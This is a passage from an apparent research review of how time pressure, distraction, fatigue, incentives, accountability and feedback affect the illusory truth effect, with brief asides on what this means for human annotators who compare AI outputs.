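Nadarevic and colleagues prefer the referential theory's explanation, in which repetition and knowledge work through the same quick associative process. Their strongest evidence concerns knowledge rather than repetition. In the second and third experiments, hurried participants told true statements from false ones as well as unhurried participants did, so they could still use what they knew while responding in less than half a second on average. In the third experiment, participants also judged easy statements faster than difficult ones (363 versus 393 milliseconds under the deadline). If using knowledge meant adding a slow check to a quick feeling, the easy statements should have taken longer.

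The experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues count against the claim that processing ease produces a fast judgment and that knowledge corrects it only later. Nadarevic and colleagues acknowledge that this does not refute dual-process theories in general. A theory in which fast processes already draw on knowledge, and slow thinking serves mainly to search for more information, predicts much the same results. They also accept that processing ease may contribute to the truth effect.

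The timing of the deadlines limits even that conclusion. Participants in the second experiment listened to each statement for about four seconds before their one-second limit began. If people start to judge a claim while taking it in, they could have retrieved the relevant knowledge before the clock started. The deadline would then have rushed their response but not most of their thinking. This is less likely in the first experiment, because pretest participants said its three-second limit was long enough to read a statement but too short to deliberate on it as well. But that experiment used only statements that people knew nothing about.

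The statements also appeared without a named source, picture or surrounding argument. Nadarevic and colleagues think time pressure may narrow the range of cues people use, though perhaps only for cues that take effort to find. Easily noticed cues might keep their influence. They warn against drawing conclusions about everyday life from isolated statements, and call for tests with other kinds of time pressure.

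### News headlines under a six-second limit

Sultan and colleagues used richer material and a deadline that included reading time. They recruited Americans through the crowdworking platform Prolific, roughly balanced between Republicans and Democrats, and analysed the answers of 760 of them. Each person judged 32 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, with an image and a source. Half of the headlines were true, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between those favouring Republicans and those favouring Democrats. The time-pressure group had six seconds to say whether a headline was accurate. This limit was only slightly tight, since the median response time in a pilot study was 6.9 seconds. Participants earned £0.05 for each correct answer and nothing for a headline if they ran out of time.

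Accuracy was 72.7% without the time limit and 69.6% with it. Estimated discrimination between true and false headlines fell by nearly a fifth, from 1.44 to 1.17, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Both groups leaned towards answering "false", and the limit did not clearly change this bias. Accuracy therefore fell for both true and false headlines. This partly agrees with work by Bago, Rand and Pennycook, whose participants became better at rejecting false headlines, but not at accepting true ones, when they could revise a hurried first answer.

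Time pressure harmed discrimination here and not in the Mannheim experiments, most likely because the time limit here included reading time. Readers also have more to examine in a headline with a picture and a source than in a line of trivia, and some of the useful clues may take a few seconds to notice.

After each judgment, participants said whether they had seen or heard about the headline before. Familiarity had by far the largest influence on their judgments. The coefficients imply that a typical participant had about a 35% chance of judging an average headline true if it was unfamiliar and an 87% chance if it was familiar. With the six-second limit, the figures were about 37% and 84%. The influence of familiarity thus fell slightly, and the interval for this change also excluded zero. A simple version of the heuristic-systematic prediction is that familiarity's influence would rise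 under time pressure.

The study gives no good evidence that time pressure changed the influence of familiarity relative to that of truth. The coefficient for familiarity fell by about 11%, from 1.50 to 1.33, while discrimination among unfamiliar headlines fell by nearly 20%. The ratio of the two, which corresponds to *e*/*q* in the choice model, rose from about 1.04 to 1.14, but that change is too small to distinguish from chance. With discrimination among familiar headlines as the denominator, the ratio fell slightly, from about 1.44 to 1.39.

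Familiarity also differs from processing ease. Sultan and colleagues did not randomly assign which headlines people had seen before, as experimenters do when they repeat statements. A person may remember a headline from a trusted newspaper, which is a good reason to believe it. Someone who has just called a headline true may also be more likely to say it seems familiar. The researchers suggest that time pressure may have weakened the feeling of ease or kept people from retrieving enough from memory to recognise some headlines. They note that the second explanation fits poorly with work by Pachur and Hertwig, in which recognising a name, such as a city's, had more influence under time pressure. But headlines are more complex than names and may take longer to recognise.

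Two other results from the study bear on the idea that haste makes people rely on simple cues. Participants were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party, and this partisan bias was equally large with and without the time limit. People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the limit did not clearly reduce their advantage. If that advantage came from slow reasoning during the task, the six-second limit should have impaired their judgments more than everyone else's. It may instead come from what they already knew or from more accurate quick judgments.

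When an annotator compares two long AI outputs under a time limit, the limit covers reading as well as deciding, as it did in the headline study. That makes the headline study the closer parallel, and its participants were less accurate under time pressure. But they had six seconds for a single headline, whereas an annotator who runs short of time may leave part of an answer unread.

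## Cognitive load, divided attention and fatigue

A second task takes up people's attention or working memory but, unlike a deadline, doesn't reduce the time they have. Distraction might therefore increase reliance on processing ease even though time pressure did not enlarge the truth effect.

Only distraction during judgment directly tests whether busy people rely more on processing ease. People who do sums while first reading a statement store less about it, and may judge it differently later even when nothing distracts them. If they instead read without distraction and do the sums while judging, they have normal memories of the statement but less capacity to use them.

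### Distraction while first reading

Begg, Anas and Farinacci tested distraction during the exposure phase in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992). Each statement came with a number that participants had to subtract from 100. If the number came first, they had to remember it while taking in the statement, but if it came afterwards, they could give the statement their full attention. Distracted participants later showed a larger truth effect.

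The usual explanation distinguishes two kinds of memory. Recollection brings back details of an earlier encounter, such as who made the claim, while familiarity is a sense of having met the claim before. A person who recollects hearing a claim ten minutes ago in the same experiment knows why it feels familiar and has no reason to take the feeling as a sign of truth. Distraction is thought to harm recollection more than familiarity, so distracted people would be less able to correct for the feeling.

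Process dissociation, a method that Jacoby introduced in 1991, estimates the two separately. Participants learn that one source always tells the truth and another always lies. The method assumes that people who recollect the source answer accordingly, and that the others answer "true" with a probability *F*, which reflects familiarity. If *R* is the probability of recollecting the source, then:

P("true" for the truthful source) = *R* + (1 − *R*) × *F*

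P("true" for the lying source) = (1 − *R*) × *F*

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives *R*, and dividing the lower line by 1 − *R* gives *F*. Suppose attentive participants call 70% of the truthful source's statements true and 42% of the liar's. Then *R* is 0.28 and *F* is about 0.58. If distraction halves *R* and leaves *F* unchanged, the rates become 64% and 50%. Participants now believe more of the liar's statements, although they rely on familiarity as much as before when recollection fails. Begg and colleagues found that distraction lowered recollection. A larger truth effect after distracted reading may therefore mean that people recollect less that could counter the feeling of ease, not that they are more inclined to trust that feeling.

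Béna (2020), in *L’effet de vérité, attribution incorrecte de la familiarité à la vérité*, repeated the subtraction experiment with small changes and a preregistered plan. The 186 people analysed had 2.5 seconds to read each statement and 2 seconds to answer each subtraction problem. Among the half who saw no labels marking which statements were true, the truth effect was 12 percentage points after distracted reading and 3 points after undistracted reading. This difference agrees with the 1992 result and counts against Béna's hypothesis that remembering a statement in detail makes it seem truer, which predicts that distraction should shrink the effect.

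But the details fit the recollection account poorly. Distraction increased the truth effect mainly for the second of the two lists participants read (14 points with distraction against 1 without) and less for the first (10 against 5), which Béna had not predicted. The average truth effect of three points among undistracted readers is also unusually small. The most serious problem is that the account depends on distraction harming memory for which list a statement came from, and it did not measurably do so. Among participants who saw truth labels, the average rates of answering "true" imply an *R* of about 0.16 with distraction and 0.11 without, a slight difference in the opposite direction to the one the account predicts.

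Béna cites work by Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber in which the truth effect was larger straight after reading than a week later. This is another difficulty for the explanation based on recollection, because delay, like distraction, weakens recollection more than familiarity and so should enlarge the effect.

A related idea, proposed by Gilbert and colleagues in the 1990s, has also been challenged. They suggested that people automatically believe whatever they understand, and reject false claims only afterwards, if they have spare mental capacity. Their participants read crime reports in which false sentences were printed in red. The false sentences had more influence on the verdicts of participants who also had to search for digits.

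Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted this experiment for 74 students in Brussels, who listened to two crime reports in which a truthful and an untruthful speaker took turns. Half of the students also counted every form of the French verb *avoir*. The untruthful speaker's statements made one crime sound worse and the other less serious, and they affected the two groups' judgments about equally (standardised effects of 0.48 with counting and 0.57 without). The experiment concerns claims that people know to be false, not processing ease, but it tests the same idea, that distraction prevents a slow correction. The undistracted students also failed to make that correction.

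### A memory load while judging

Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, applied cognitive load during the judgment phase instead. They expected the truth effect to shrink only in people with both the capacity and the motivation to think carefully.

In their first experiment, 113 students listened to 26 statements and rated how interesting each one was. They then had a minute to memorise a string of eight characters. Half wrote it down at once, while the others had to remember it until they had judged 20 written statements, half of which were repeated. The researchers asked some students for their first intuitive judgment and others for accurate, careful ones. In the table, any rating above the midpoint of the seven-point scale counts as "true".

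| Instructions | Memory load | Repeated statements called true | New statements called true | Truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | 70.8% | 46.1% | 24.7 points |
| Careful | Yes | 80.5% | 40.9% | 39.6 points |
| Intuitive | No | 85.0% | 45.7% | 39.3 points |
| Intuitive | Yes | 75.8% | 42.3% | 33.5 points |

The ratings showed the same pattern. Overall, students rated repeated statements 1.45 scale points truer than new ones. The gap was 1.03 points among careful students without a load, reliably smaller than in the other three groups combined (*d* = 0.40, *p* = 0.02).

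This supports the prediction that people need both capacity and care, but not the simpler claim that load increases reliance on ease. Load raised the truth effect by about 15 percentage points among careful students and lowered it by about 6 points among intuitive ones. Averaged over the two instructions, it made no reliable difference. The support therefore comes from one group of roughly 28 people, who still showed a truth effect of 25 points. Garcia-Marques and colleagues acknowledge that they did not keep track of which statements were true, so the careful students may have become better at telling true from false, or they may just have trusted repetition less.

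The second experiment varied print contrast instead of repetition. Sixty-two students judged 40 new statements, half in colours that stood out from the white background and half in pale ones. Students who were careful and had no load rated the easy-to-read statements as less true than the pale ones, a reversal of the usual effect (*p* = 0.007). The other three groups together showed a small effect in the usual direction (*p* = 0.047).

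The reversal was about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the ordinary effect in the other groups was about 0.1, according to a rough calculation from the published means and test statistics. Each group had only about 15 people. Across all participants, statements in strong and weak contrast both averaged 4.22, so the experiment found no overall effect of contrast on judged truth. Real effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but chance differences between small groups can produce much the same pattern.

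Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that students with spare attention noticed the print contrast, suspected that it was biasing them and overcorrected. This is plausible, since print contrast is easier to notice than the effects of having heard a sentence before. But the researchers had expected the effect to shrink or disappear, not to reverse, and thought of this explanation only after seeing the results. The explanation needs to be tested with several times as many people.

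Response times in the second experiment raise a problem for the load itself.

| Instructions | Seconds per statement, no load | Seconds per statement, memory load |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| Intuitive | 5.1 | 8.9 |

Students given intuitive instructions took nearly four seconds longer per statement if they had a string to remember. Garcia-Marques and colleagues think the students used the extra time to make up for the lost working memory. Some of it may have gone into silently rehearsing the string. Either way, participants could slow down, so the load did more than reduce their capacity. It also removed the difference in speed between the careful and intuitive instructions, which makes it doubtful that the loaded students with intuitive instructions were giving their first impressions. To prevent people from using extra time to compensate for the load, an experimenter would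 have to combine it with a deadline.

### A second task that shrinks the truth effect

In *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024) tested the preregistered hypothesis that distraction would enlarge the truth effect by drawing attention away from the question of truth. They found some evidence that distraction reduced the effect instead.

In the main task, participants saw a trivia statement for three seconds. A line then appeared under one of its words, and they had to say whether the word had fewer than three vowels. In the judgment phase, they then rated the statement's truth on a six-point scale. The first experiment, with 132 online workers, compared people who did the vowel task in both phases, people who judged whether the underlined word named something bigger than a shoebox, and people who had no second task. The truth effect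 did not differ reliably between the groups.

The next two experiments varied when participants counted vowels. The second had 181 online workers and the third had 162 university students. Higher ratings mean "truer".

| When participants counted vowels | Experiment 2: repeated / new | Experiment 2: truth effect | Experiment 3: repeated / new | Experiment 3: truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.23 / 3.62 | 0.61 | 4.59 / 3.33 | 1.26 |
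| While first reading | 4.03 / 3.74 | 0.29 | 4.09 / 3.34 | 0.77 |
| While judging | 4.19 / 3.80 | 0.41 | 4.10 / 3.31 | 0.79 |
| In both phases | 3.78 / 3.74 | 0.04 | 3.84 / 3.48 | 0.36 |

(The truth effects are the ones Ly and colleagues report. Two of them differ by 0.02 from the gap between the means.)

In both experiments, the truth effect was largest when participants had no second task and smallest when they had one during both reading and judging. The interaction was modest in the second experiment (*p* = 0.033) and clearer in the third (*p* = 0.001). Distraction in both phases reduced the effect by roughly the sum of the reductions from distraction in each phase alone, which would make sense if each phase contributes separately.

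The evidence is weaker for load during the judgment phase alone, where the truth effect fell by about 0.2 points in the second experiment and 0.5 in the third. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, neither drop is clearly different from zero. Counting vowels in both phases reduced the truth effect most, but the first experiment included the same condition and found no reliable reduction. Still, none of the three experiments showed any sign of the increase that the heuristic-systematic account predicts.

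Ly and colleagues explain the reduction with the referential theory. Counting vowels directs attention to the spelling of one word, so the first reading leaves fewer links in memory for the second to reactivate. As support, they cite an experiment by Begg, Armour and Kerr, in which people who had first read only the topic ("hen's body temperature") showed a smaller truth effect than people who had read the full claim.

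The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues fits this explanation to some extent. The truth effect was larger in studies that showed each statement for more than five seconds in the exposure phase than in those that showed it more briefly. But the studies also differed in other ways, and the result weakened under different assumptions about missing data. Reading time also differed between groups in Ly's experiments, where the group without a second task saw each statement for ten seconds while the others went at their own pace after the first three. This difference can't explain the smaller effect among people who counted vowels only while judging, since they had the full ten seconds at first reading.

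Careless answers could produce part of the same pattern. In all three experiments, people who answered the vowel questions more accurately had a larger truth effect, with a pooled correlation of 0.25 when an earlier pilot study is included. In the first two experiments, the accurate counters had truth effects similar to those of people with no second task, so the reduction came mostly from people who counted badly. Ly and colleagues think that accurate counters may have paid closer attention to the statements or had more working memory to spare. But anyone who clicks at random will get the vowel questions wrong and rate repeated and new statements alike. In the third experiment, vowel counting in both phases moved the average ratings of repeated and new statements towards 3.5, the middle of the scale, as random answers would. In the second experiment, the average for new statements moved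 slightly away from the middle. In terms of the choice model, the second task may have reduced the influence of ease in particular or just added noise.

Vowel counting also differs from a memory load because participants answered the vowel question between reading a statement and rating it, so the task interrupted the judgment instead of running alongside it. This may be why Ly's results differ so much from those of Garcia-Marques and colleagues, who found that load increased the truth effect among careful students. Differences in effort may be another reason. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suspect that participants in ordinary truth-effect experiments are not very engaged. If so, they do little careful thinking for a second task to disrupt, like the students told to answer intuitively, whose truth effect did not grow under load either.

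### Load and the ease of recalling arguments

Load has had the predicted effect in a different task. People tend to treat the ease of thinking of something as information. If examples of their own assertiveness come readily to mind, for instance, they conclude that they are assertive. Schwarz and colleagues separated this feeling of ease from the examples themselves by asking people to recall either a few examples or many. Recalling many provides more evidence but feels harder, so people who go by the evidence should rate themselves as more assertive after recalling many, and people who go by ease should do so after recalling a few.

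Greifeneder and Bless (2007), in *Relying on accessible content versus accessibility experiences*, combined this method with a memory load. In their first experiment, 87 students at Mannheim recalled two or five arguments for a new quarterly charge for seeing a doctor. Some then rated the charge while remembering an eight-digit number, and had at most seven seconds to answer each question. In the second experiment, 80 students recalled two or eight examples of their own assertiveness and rated themselves while remembering either eight digits or two. Higher ratings are more favourable.

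| Experiment and load | Rating after recalling few | Rating after recalling many |
|---|---|---|
| 1, eight digits and a time limit | 3.81 | 2.81 |
| 1, no load or limit | 3.46 | 4.29 |
| 2, eight digits | 5.46 | 4.82 |
| 2, two digits | 4.40 | 5.65 |

The interaction was reliable in both experiments. Students under load gave higher ratings after recalling few items, while the others gave higher ratings after recalling many. This may be because the students who weren't under load went back over their examples when rating. In the second experiment, students with two digits to remember took 4.7 seconds per rating after recalling two examples and 5.9 seconds after recalling eight, while those with eight digits to remember took about 4 seconds in both cases.

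A third experiment put all 43 participants under load and gave some of them a reason to distrust how easy or hard recall felt. The screen turned yellow while they recalled arguments, and the researchers told these participants that the colour had made recall easier or harder. They then rated the charge higher after recalling many arguments (5.41) than after recalling few (3.59), whereas participants not given this explanation rated it lower after recalling many (4.79) than after recalling few (6.11). So people under load could still set the feeling aside. Greifeneder and Bless note that Menon and Raghubir had found that participants under load relied on ease even after a hint that it was uninformative, and suggest that this hint was too weak.

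The direct evidence that students under load based their judgments on ease is modest. In each of the three experiments, the difference between the few and many conditions under an ordinary load had a one-sided *p*-value of roughly 0.07 to 0.09. A rough calculation combining the three gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.015, so the pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Load may not have made ease count for more, either, because the method measures the net result of two opposing influences. Suppose that in the second experiment ease always moved ratings by 0.64 points in favour of few examples, and that the examples themselves moved them by 1.89 points in favour of many when students had only two digits to remember. The net result would be 1.25 points in favour of many, as observed. If remembering eight digits removed the influence of the examples and left only that of ease, the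 net result would be 0.64 points in favour of few, also as observed. In the choice model, the quality weight would fall and the ease weight would stay the same.

That reading helps explain why the truth-effect experiments came out differently. A memory load or a deadline has little to interfere with when people judge obscure trivia, because they have little to think over, unlike students who had just listed arguments.

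Ease also arises at different times in the two tasks. Greifeneder and Bless deliberately added the load after participants had finished recalling. An earlier load might have changed which arguments participants recalled or made recall feel harder, and the ratings would not have shown how loaded and unloaded participants used the same feeling. In a truth-effect experiment, ease arises as people read the statement they are judging, so a load in the judgment phase can weaken the feeling as well as change how much people rely on it.

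The seven-second limit in the first recall experiment also stopped students from making up for the load by slowing down, but the time pressure may itself have contributed to the result. In the second experiment, students with the heavier load answered faster, in 4.0 seconds on average compared with 5.3 seconds for the others.

Comparing two AI outputs partly resembles both tasks. An annotator usually has content to check, as the students did with their arguments, so distraction could make choices depend less on quality and more on ease. But the ease arises during the comparison, as in a truth-effect experiment, so a distracted annotator may also notice less of it.

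### Fatigue

Direct tests of whether fatigue changes the truth effect seem rare, if any exist. An experimenter could keep people awake overnight, give them hours of demanding work before the ratings, or follow them through a long rating session. Ye and colleagues coded more than a dozen features of 182 truth-effect studies, but neither fatigue nor cognitive load was among them. Ordinary experiments are also too short to reveal much about fatigue incidentally. Ly and colleagues' sessions lasted about 25 minutes, and Garcia-Marques and colleagues asked for only 20 or 40 truth ratings.

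Studies of cognitive load can't fill this gap. The experimenter decides when a memory load begins and ends, and the person carrying it may be alert and trying hard. Fatigue builds up gradually and may reduce people's willingness to make an effort as much as their ability. Tired people might settle for less certainty and go with whatever feels right, which would enlarge the truth effect. Or they might skim, so that neither the ease of a statement nor its content influences them much, which would shrink the effect. Finding out which happens requires experiments with tired people.

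Such an experiment would have to separate fatigue from forgetting. If participants read all the statements at the start and then judge them for two hours, they make their last judgments when they are most tired but also after the longest delay. A short exposure phase before each block of judgments would keep the delay constant, and randomly chosen participants could rest between blocks. Some statements should be about things participants know something about, to show whether fatigue also makes them worse at telling true from false.

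The experiment would also need about 200 rested and 200 tired people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average truth effect from 10 percentage points to 15. This assumes that the truth effect varies as much between participants as it did in Béna's experiment, where the standard deviation was about 18 points. Audits that record annotators' state during paid work could cover more people and longer sessions. But the annotators who work longest may differ from the rest in other ways, and the tasks they do late in a session may differ from the early ones.

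## Accuracy goals, accountability, feedback and money

Someone with plenty of time and no distractions may still judge by ease because a careful answer isn't worth the effort to them. The heuristic-systematic model predicts that giving people a reason to be accurate will shrink the truth effect. In the experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, asking for careful judgments shrank the effect only among students with no memory load. Later, larger experiments offered people money.

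### Paying for correct answers

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, recruited 321 people on a university campus. Participants read 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each, then judged those statements and 60 new ones. They knew that half of the statements were false. Everyone received a flat fee of €4. One group also won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, a second group won or lost 5 cents per answer, and a third received only the fee. A perfect score added €12 to the fee in the first group and €6 in the second.

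Payment made participants slower, with paid participants averaging 4.2 to 4.3 seconds per judgment and unpaid participants 3.8. Participants called 63.3% of repeated statements true and 50.7% of new ones, a truth effect of about 13 percentage points that payment did not reliably change. Payment did not improve accuracy either. Participants were right 52.1% of the time when playing for 10 cents, 51.3% for 5 cents and 52.5% for no money.

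Payment could still reduce the truth effect modestly. In an unplanned comparison, Speckmann and Unkelbach found a slightly smaller effect in the two paid groups combined than in the unpaid group (*p* = 0.048). They give averages of 12.1 and 13.4 points, but a rough calculation from their test statistics implies a wider gap of about 4 points (95% interval about 0 to 8). They also report a Bayes factor of 6.4 in favour of no difference, which depends on the software's default assumptions about how large an effect might be.

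The payment scheme gave people very little reason to stop relying on ease, because repetition was unrelated to truth. In the choice model, removing the influence of repetition while keeping the influence of knowledge the same would have earned a participant in the 10-cent group less than two extra cents over the whole experiment. Participants also didn't learn which answers were right until the end. As Speckmann and Unkelbach point out, they had no reason to doubt that ease was a useful cue, so a person who badly wanted to be right might have kept using it. Pay might matter more in a task where the easier option is often wrong.

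Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes two similar experiments by Nadia Brashier and David Rand with nearly 1,200 online workers. Participants rated how interesting 16 statements were, then judged these and 16 new ones. Half could win $1 if one randomly chosen answer was correct, which made each answer worth about three cents. The bonus made no difference, even in the second experiment, where a reminder of it accompanied every statement.

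*The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* reports an experiment in which 668 people judged false claims about commonly known facts, many of which participants could have corrected from memory. Repetition made the claims seem more accurate, and instructions meant to motivate participants made no difference. However, an instruction is a weak incentive and may not have made anyone try harder.

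### Stakes of a month's income

Bonuses of a few euros may be too small to have an effect. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested a much larger bonus with 1,236 students in Nairobi, though they did not test the truth effect or any other effect of processing ease. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus. The researchers then randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer to one of two further questions. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

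One task was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In another task, participants estimated the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, which people overestimate because they neglect how rare the disease is. In a third, participants chose which cards to turn over to check a rule.

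| Task | Increase in response time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +10 points |
| Probability problem, given in percentages | 47% | 11% | −3 points |
| Probability problem, given in counts of people | 52% | 25% | +8 points |
| Card rule, abstract | 30% | 19% | −5 points |
| Card rule, about the drinking age | 28% | 59% | +3 points |

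Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically reliable. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and the large bonus did not reduce that number's effect on their estimates. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students to forecast the results. On average, they expected performance to be about 25% better with the large bonus than with the small one.

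Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a first impression but does not give them the right way to look at a harder problem. People can discover their mistake in the bat-and-ball question by adding up the prices, but they usually have no similar way to check an obscure trivia statement.

### Motivation and the ease of recall

Motivation seems to change how people use the ease of recalling examples or arguments, but studies differ on the direction. In *Constructing perceptions of vulnerability*, Rothman and Schwarz (1998) asked people to recall either three or eight behaviours that raise or lower the risk of heart disease. People for whom heart disease was not personally relevant judged their risk by how easy the recall was, so they felt more at risk after recalling three risky behaviours than after recalling eight. Those for whom it was relevant relied on what they had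 recalled.

This fits the heuristic-systematic prediction, but relevance depended on family history of heart disease, which the researchers could not assign at random. People with affected relatives may also know more about the risks. As with memory load, the result could instead mean that relevance changed how much weight people gave to the behaviours themselves, not how much they gave to ease.

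Wänke and Bless reported the opposite pattern in 2000, with ease of recall mattering more when people were motivated to think. Tormala, Petty and Briñol found something similar in 2002. They proposed that people become more confident in their thoughts when arguments come to mind easily, and that this confidence matters only to people who have thought enough to have ideas worth trusting. Unmotivated people would then use ease as a shortcut, while motivated people would take it as a sign of how good their arguments are.

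In a 2011 review, Greifeneder, Bless and Pham list five kinds of condition that affect reliance on feelings, including how intensively people think and whether the feeling seems relevant to the judgment. Relevance may help to reconcile the findings, since a motivated person who considers ease relevant has no reason to discard it. It also means that predicting the effect of motivation requires knowing what people take the feeling to mean.

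### Accountability

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone. In one of Chaiken's (1980) experiments, people counted as having a high stake in the topic if they expected to discuss it at a later session. They paid more attention to the arguments and relied less on the communicator's likeability than the other participants did. This is encouraging for the dual-process prediction, but likeability is a different cue from processing ease.

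Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, because afterwards they tend to defend what they already think. They must not know the audience's views, because they may adopt those views as their own. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people reached their judgment rather than only in the result.

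More careful thought reduces a bias only if too little thought causes it. Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details when making predictions, apparently because they were trying to use all the information available. Accountable people might therefore dismiss ease of processing as a poor reason to believe a claim, or they might search harder for evidence and treat the claim's familiarity as evidence.

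No published experiment appears to have made people accountable for their truth judgments and measured whether the truth effect changed. In the closest evidence, Halberstadt and Catty (2008) reported that people relied less on familiarity when they thought about reasons for their judgments. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, suggest that people asked for reasons prefer information they can rationally justify. But a justifiable reason is not always accurate. Someone who has to explain a choice between two texts may favour the one with the more obvious talking points.

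### Thoughtful and able people

If careful thinking reduced reliance on ease, people who habitually think carefully should show a smaller truth effect. Psychologists measure this habit with a questionnaire on need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. In 1991, Arkes and colleagues found no link between need for cognition and the truth effect, and neither did Boehm in 1994. In 2020, Newman and colleagues found a larger truth effect among people high in need for cognition, but only when nobody had warned them that some statements were false. The link was not reliable in a second experiment.

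De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, combined seven studies with 2,196 participants. Repetition increased belief in every study. The size of the increase was not reliably related to intelligence, scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, or how intuitive or analytical people said they were. The Bayes factors in favour of no relationship ranged from 6.5 to 21. Scores on one questionnaire about rational thinking correlated significantly with the size of the increase, positively in one study and negatively in another, but these correlations cancelled out in the pooled data.

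Intelligence may influence the truth effect even if the two are not correlated. De keersmaecker and colleagues had expected more intelligent people to show a larger truth effect, because they should take in and remember more of what they read. If more intelligent people are also better at questioning a feeling of familiarity, the two influences could offset each other.

### How reliably one person's truth effect can be measured

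Researchers can find a correlation between a trait and the truth effect only if they measure both reliably enough. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) tested whether people who show a large truth effect one week also show a large one the next. In their first experiment, 166 people judged 20 repeated and 20 new statements in each of two online sessions about a week apart. On average, participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones in both sessions, but the correlation between the sizes of their truth effects in the two sessions was only 0.04 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.19).

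The second experiment measured how much 116 students raised their ratings when they saw the same statements again a week later. The correlation between two such measurements was 0.12 (−0.06 to 0.30). Calio and colleagues also split each person's answers randomly in half and correlated the truth effect in the two halves. These correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.20 across the two experiments, so the measure was too noisy to rank people even within a session.

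Noise of this kind shrinks any correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between need for cognition and the truth effect is 0.5, and reliability is 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.1 for the truth-effect score. The observed correlation would be about 0.14, and a study would need about 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. A Bayes factor doesn't solve this problem, because it compares hypotheses about the shrunken correlation.

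But this is not a reason to dismiss all the null results. In one of the studies by De keersmaecker and colleagues, 231 people each judged 30 repeated and 30 new statements. If everyone had the same underlying truth effect, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The actual figure was 22, which implies that roughly two thirds of the variance was not due to chance. Differences in plausibility between the sets of statements may explain some of this, but probably not most of it.

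The same calculation gives a reliability of at least 0.4 in the three studies that measured intelligence. With 606 people in total, these studies would probably have detected a true correlation of 0.2 or more. There is thus fairly good evidence that intelligence does not protect people from the truth effect. The evidence on need for cognition is weaker, because the studies are few and inconsistent.

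Calio and colleagues also discuss a recent preprint by De keersmaecker and others, who collected 108,600 truth judgments over five sessions and found reliable, stable differences between people. Calio and colleagues see no obvious explanation for the disagreement but note that the preprint used many more judgments, a more elaborate statistical model and a shorter gap between reading and judging.

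### Learning whether to trust ease

Feedback, unlike money or a wish to be right, can show people whether ease has been leading them to correct answers. Unkelbach had already shown that people can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Scholl and colleagues asked whether people rely on ease more after it has led them to correct answers.

Participants judged obscure trivia statements printed in strong or weak contrast. All the statements were true, but the researchers gave false feedback. In one group, the feedback marked every readable statement as true and every pale one as false. In the other group, the feedback was unrelated to readability. The researchers calculated the percentage of answers in which participants called a readable statement true or a pale one false. A score of 50% means no overall reliance on ease of reading, while 60% means that participants called readable statements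 true 20 percentage points more often than pale ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Later feedback trials: ease reliable / uninformative | Trials after feedback ended: ease reliable / uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 58% / 46% | not included |
| 2 | 70 | 58% / 51% | 62% / 53% |
| 3 | 48 | 60% / 49% | 61% / 51% |
| 4 | 50 | 65% / 47% | 61% / 47% |
| 5 | 43 | 50% / 45% | 48% / 49% |

In the first four experiments, participants who had learned that ease was reliable ended up relying on it clearly more often than chance would predict, and they continued when the feedback stopped. The experiments were small, and in the second the growth in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.14), but the pattern recurred. In the first set of trials, scores in both groups were mostly close to 50%, so the feedback may have created much of the reliance on ease instead of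 strengthening an existing habit.

The fourth experiment makes it less likely that participants had learned a rule about colours without paying attention to ease. After the feedback ended, the researchers stopped varying the contrast and made some statements hard to read by squeezing the letters together and turning the text upside down. Participants who had learned to trust ease still favoured the readable statements.

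The fifth experiment was meant to rule out the possibility that people had learned to link truth with any visible cue. In the final trials, all the statements were equally readable but had orange or blue frames, and the frames did not affect judgments. This test is weak because the group that was supposed to learn to trust ease had not done so, and therefore had learned no link that it could apply to the frames. Scholl and colleagues think the failure to learn may have been due to chance.

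Only one of the 43 participants in that experiment mentioned wondering whether contrast indicated truth, and that person was in the group for which it didn't. People may therefore change how much they rely on ease without noticing. Preference annotators could do the same if the answers marked as correct in their training or quality checks happen to be easier to read.

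## Deliberation at first reading and on second thought

Deadlines in the judgment phase did not increase the truth effect, and bonuses reduced it only slightly or not at all. What people do when they first read a statement seems to matter more. If they judge its truth then, repeating the statement later adds much less to its credibility, and sometimes nothing.

### What 182 studies show

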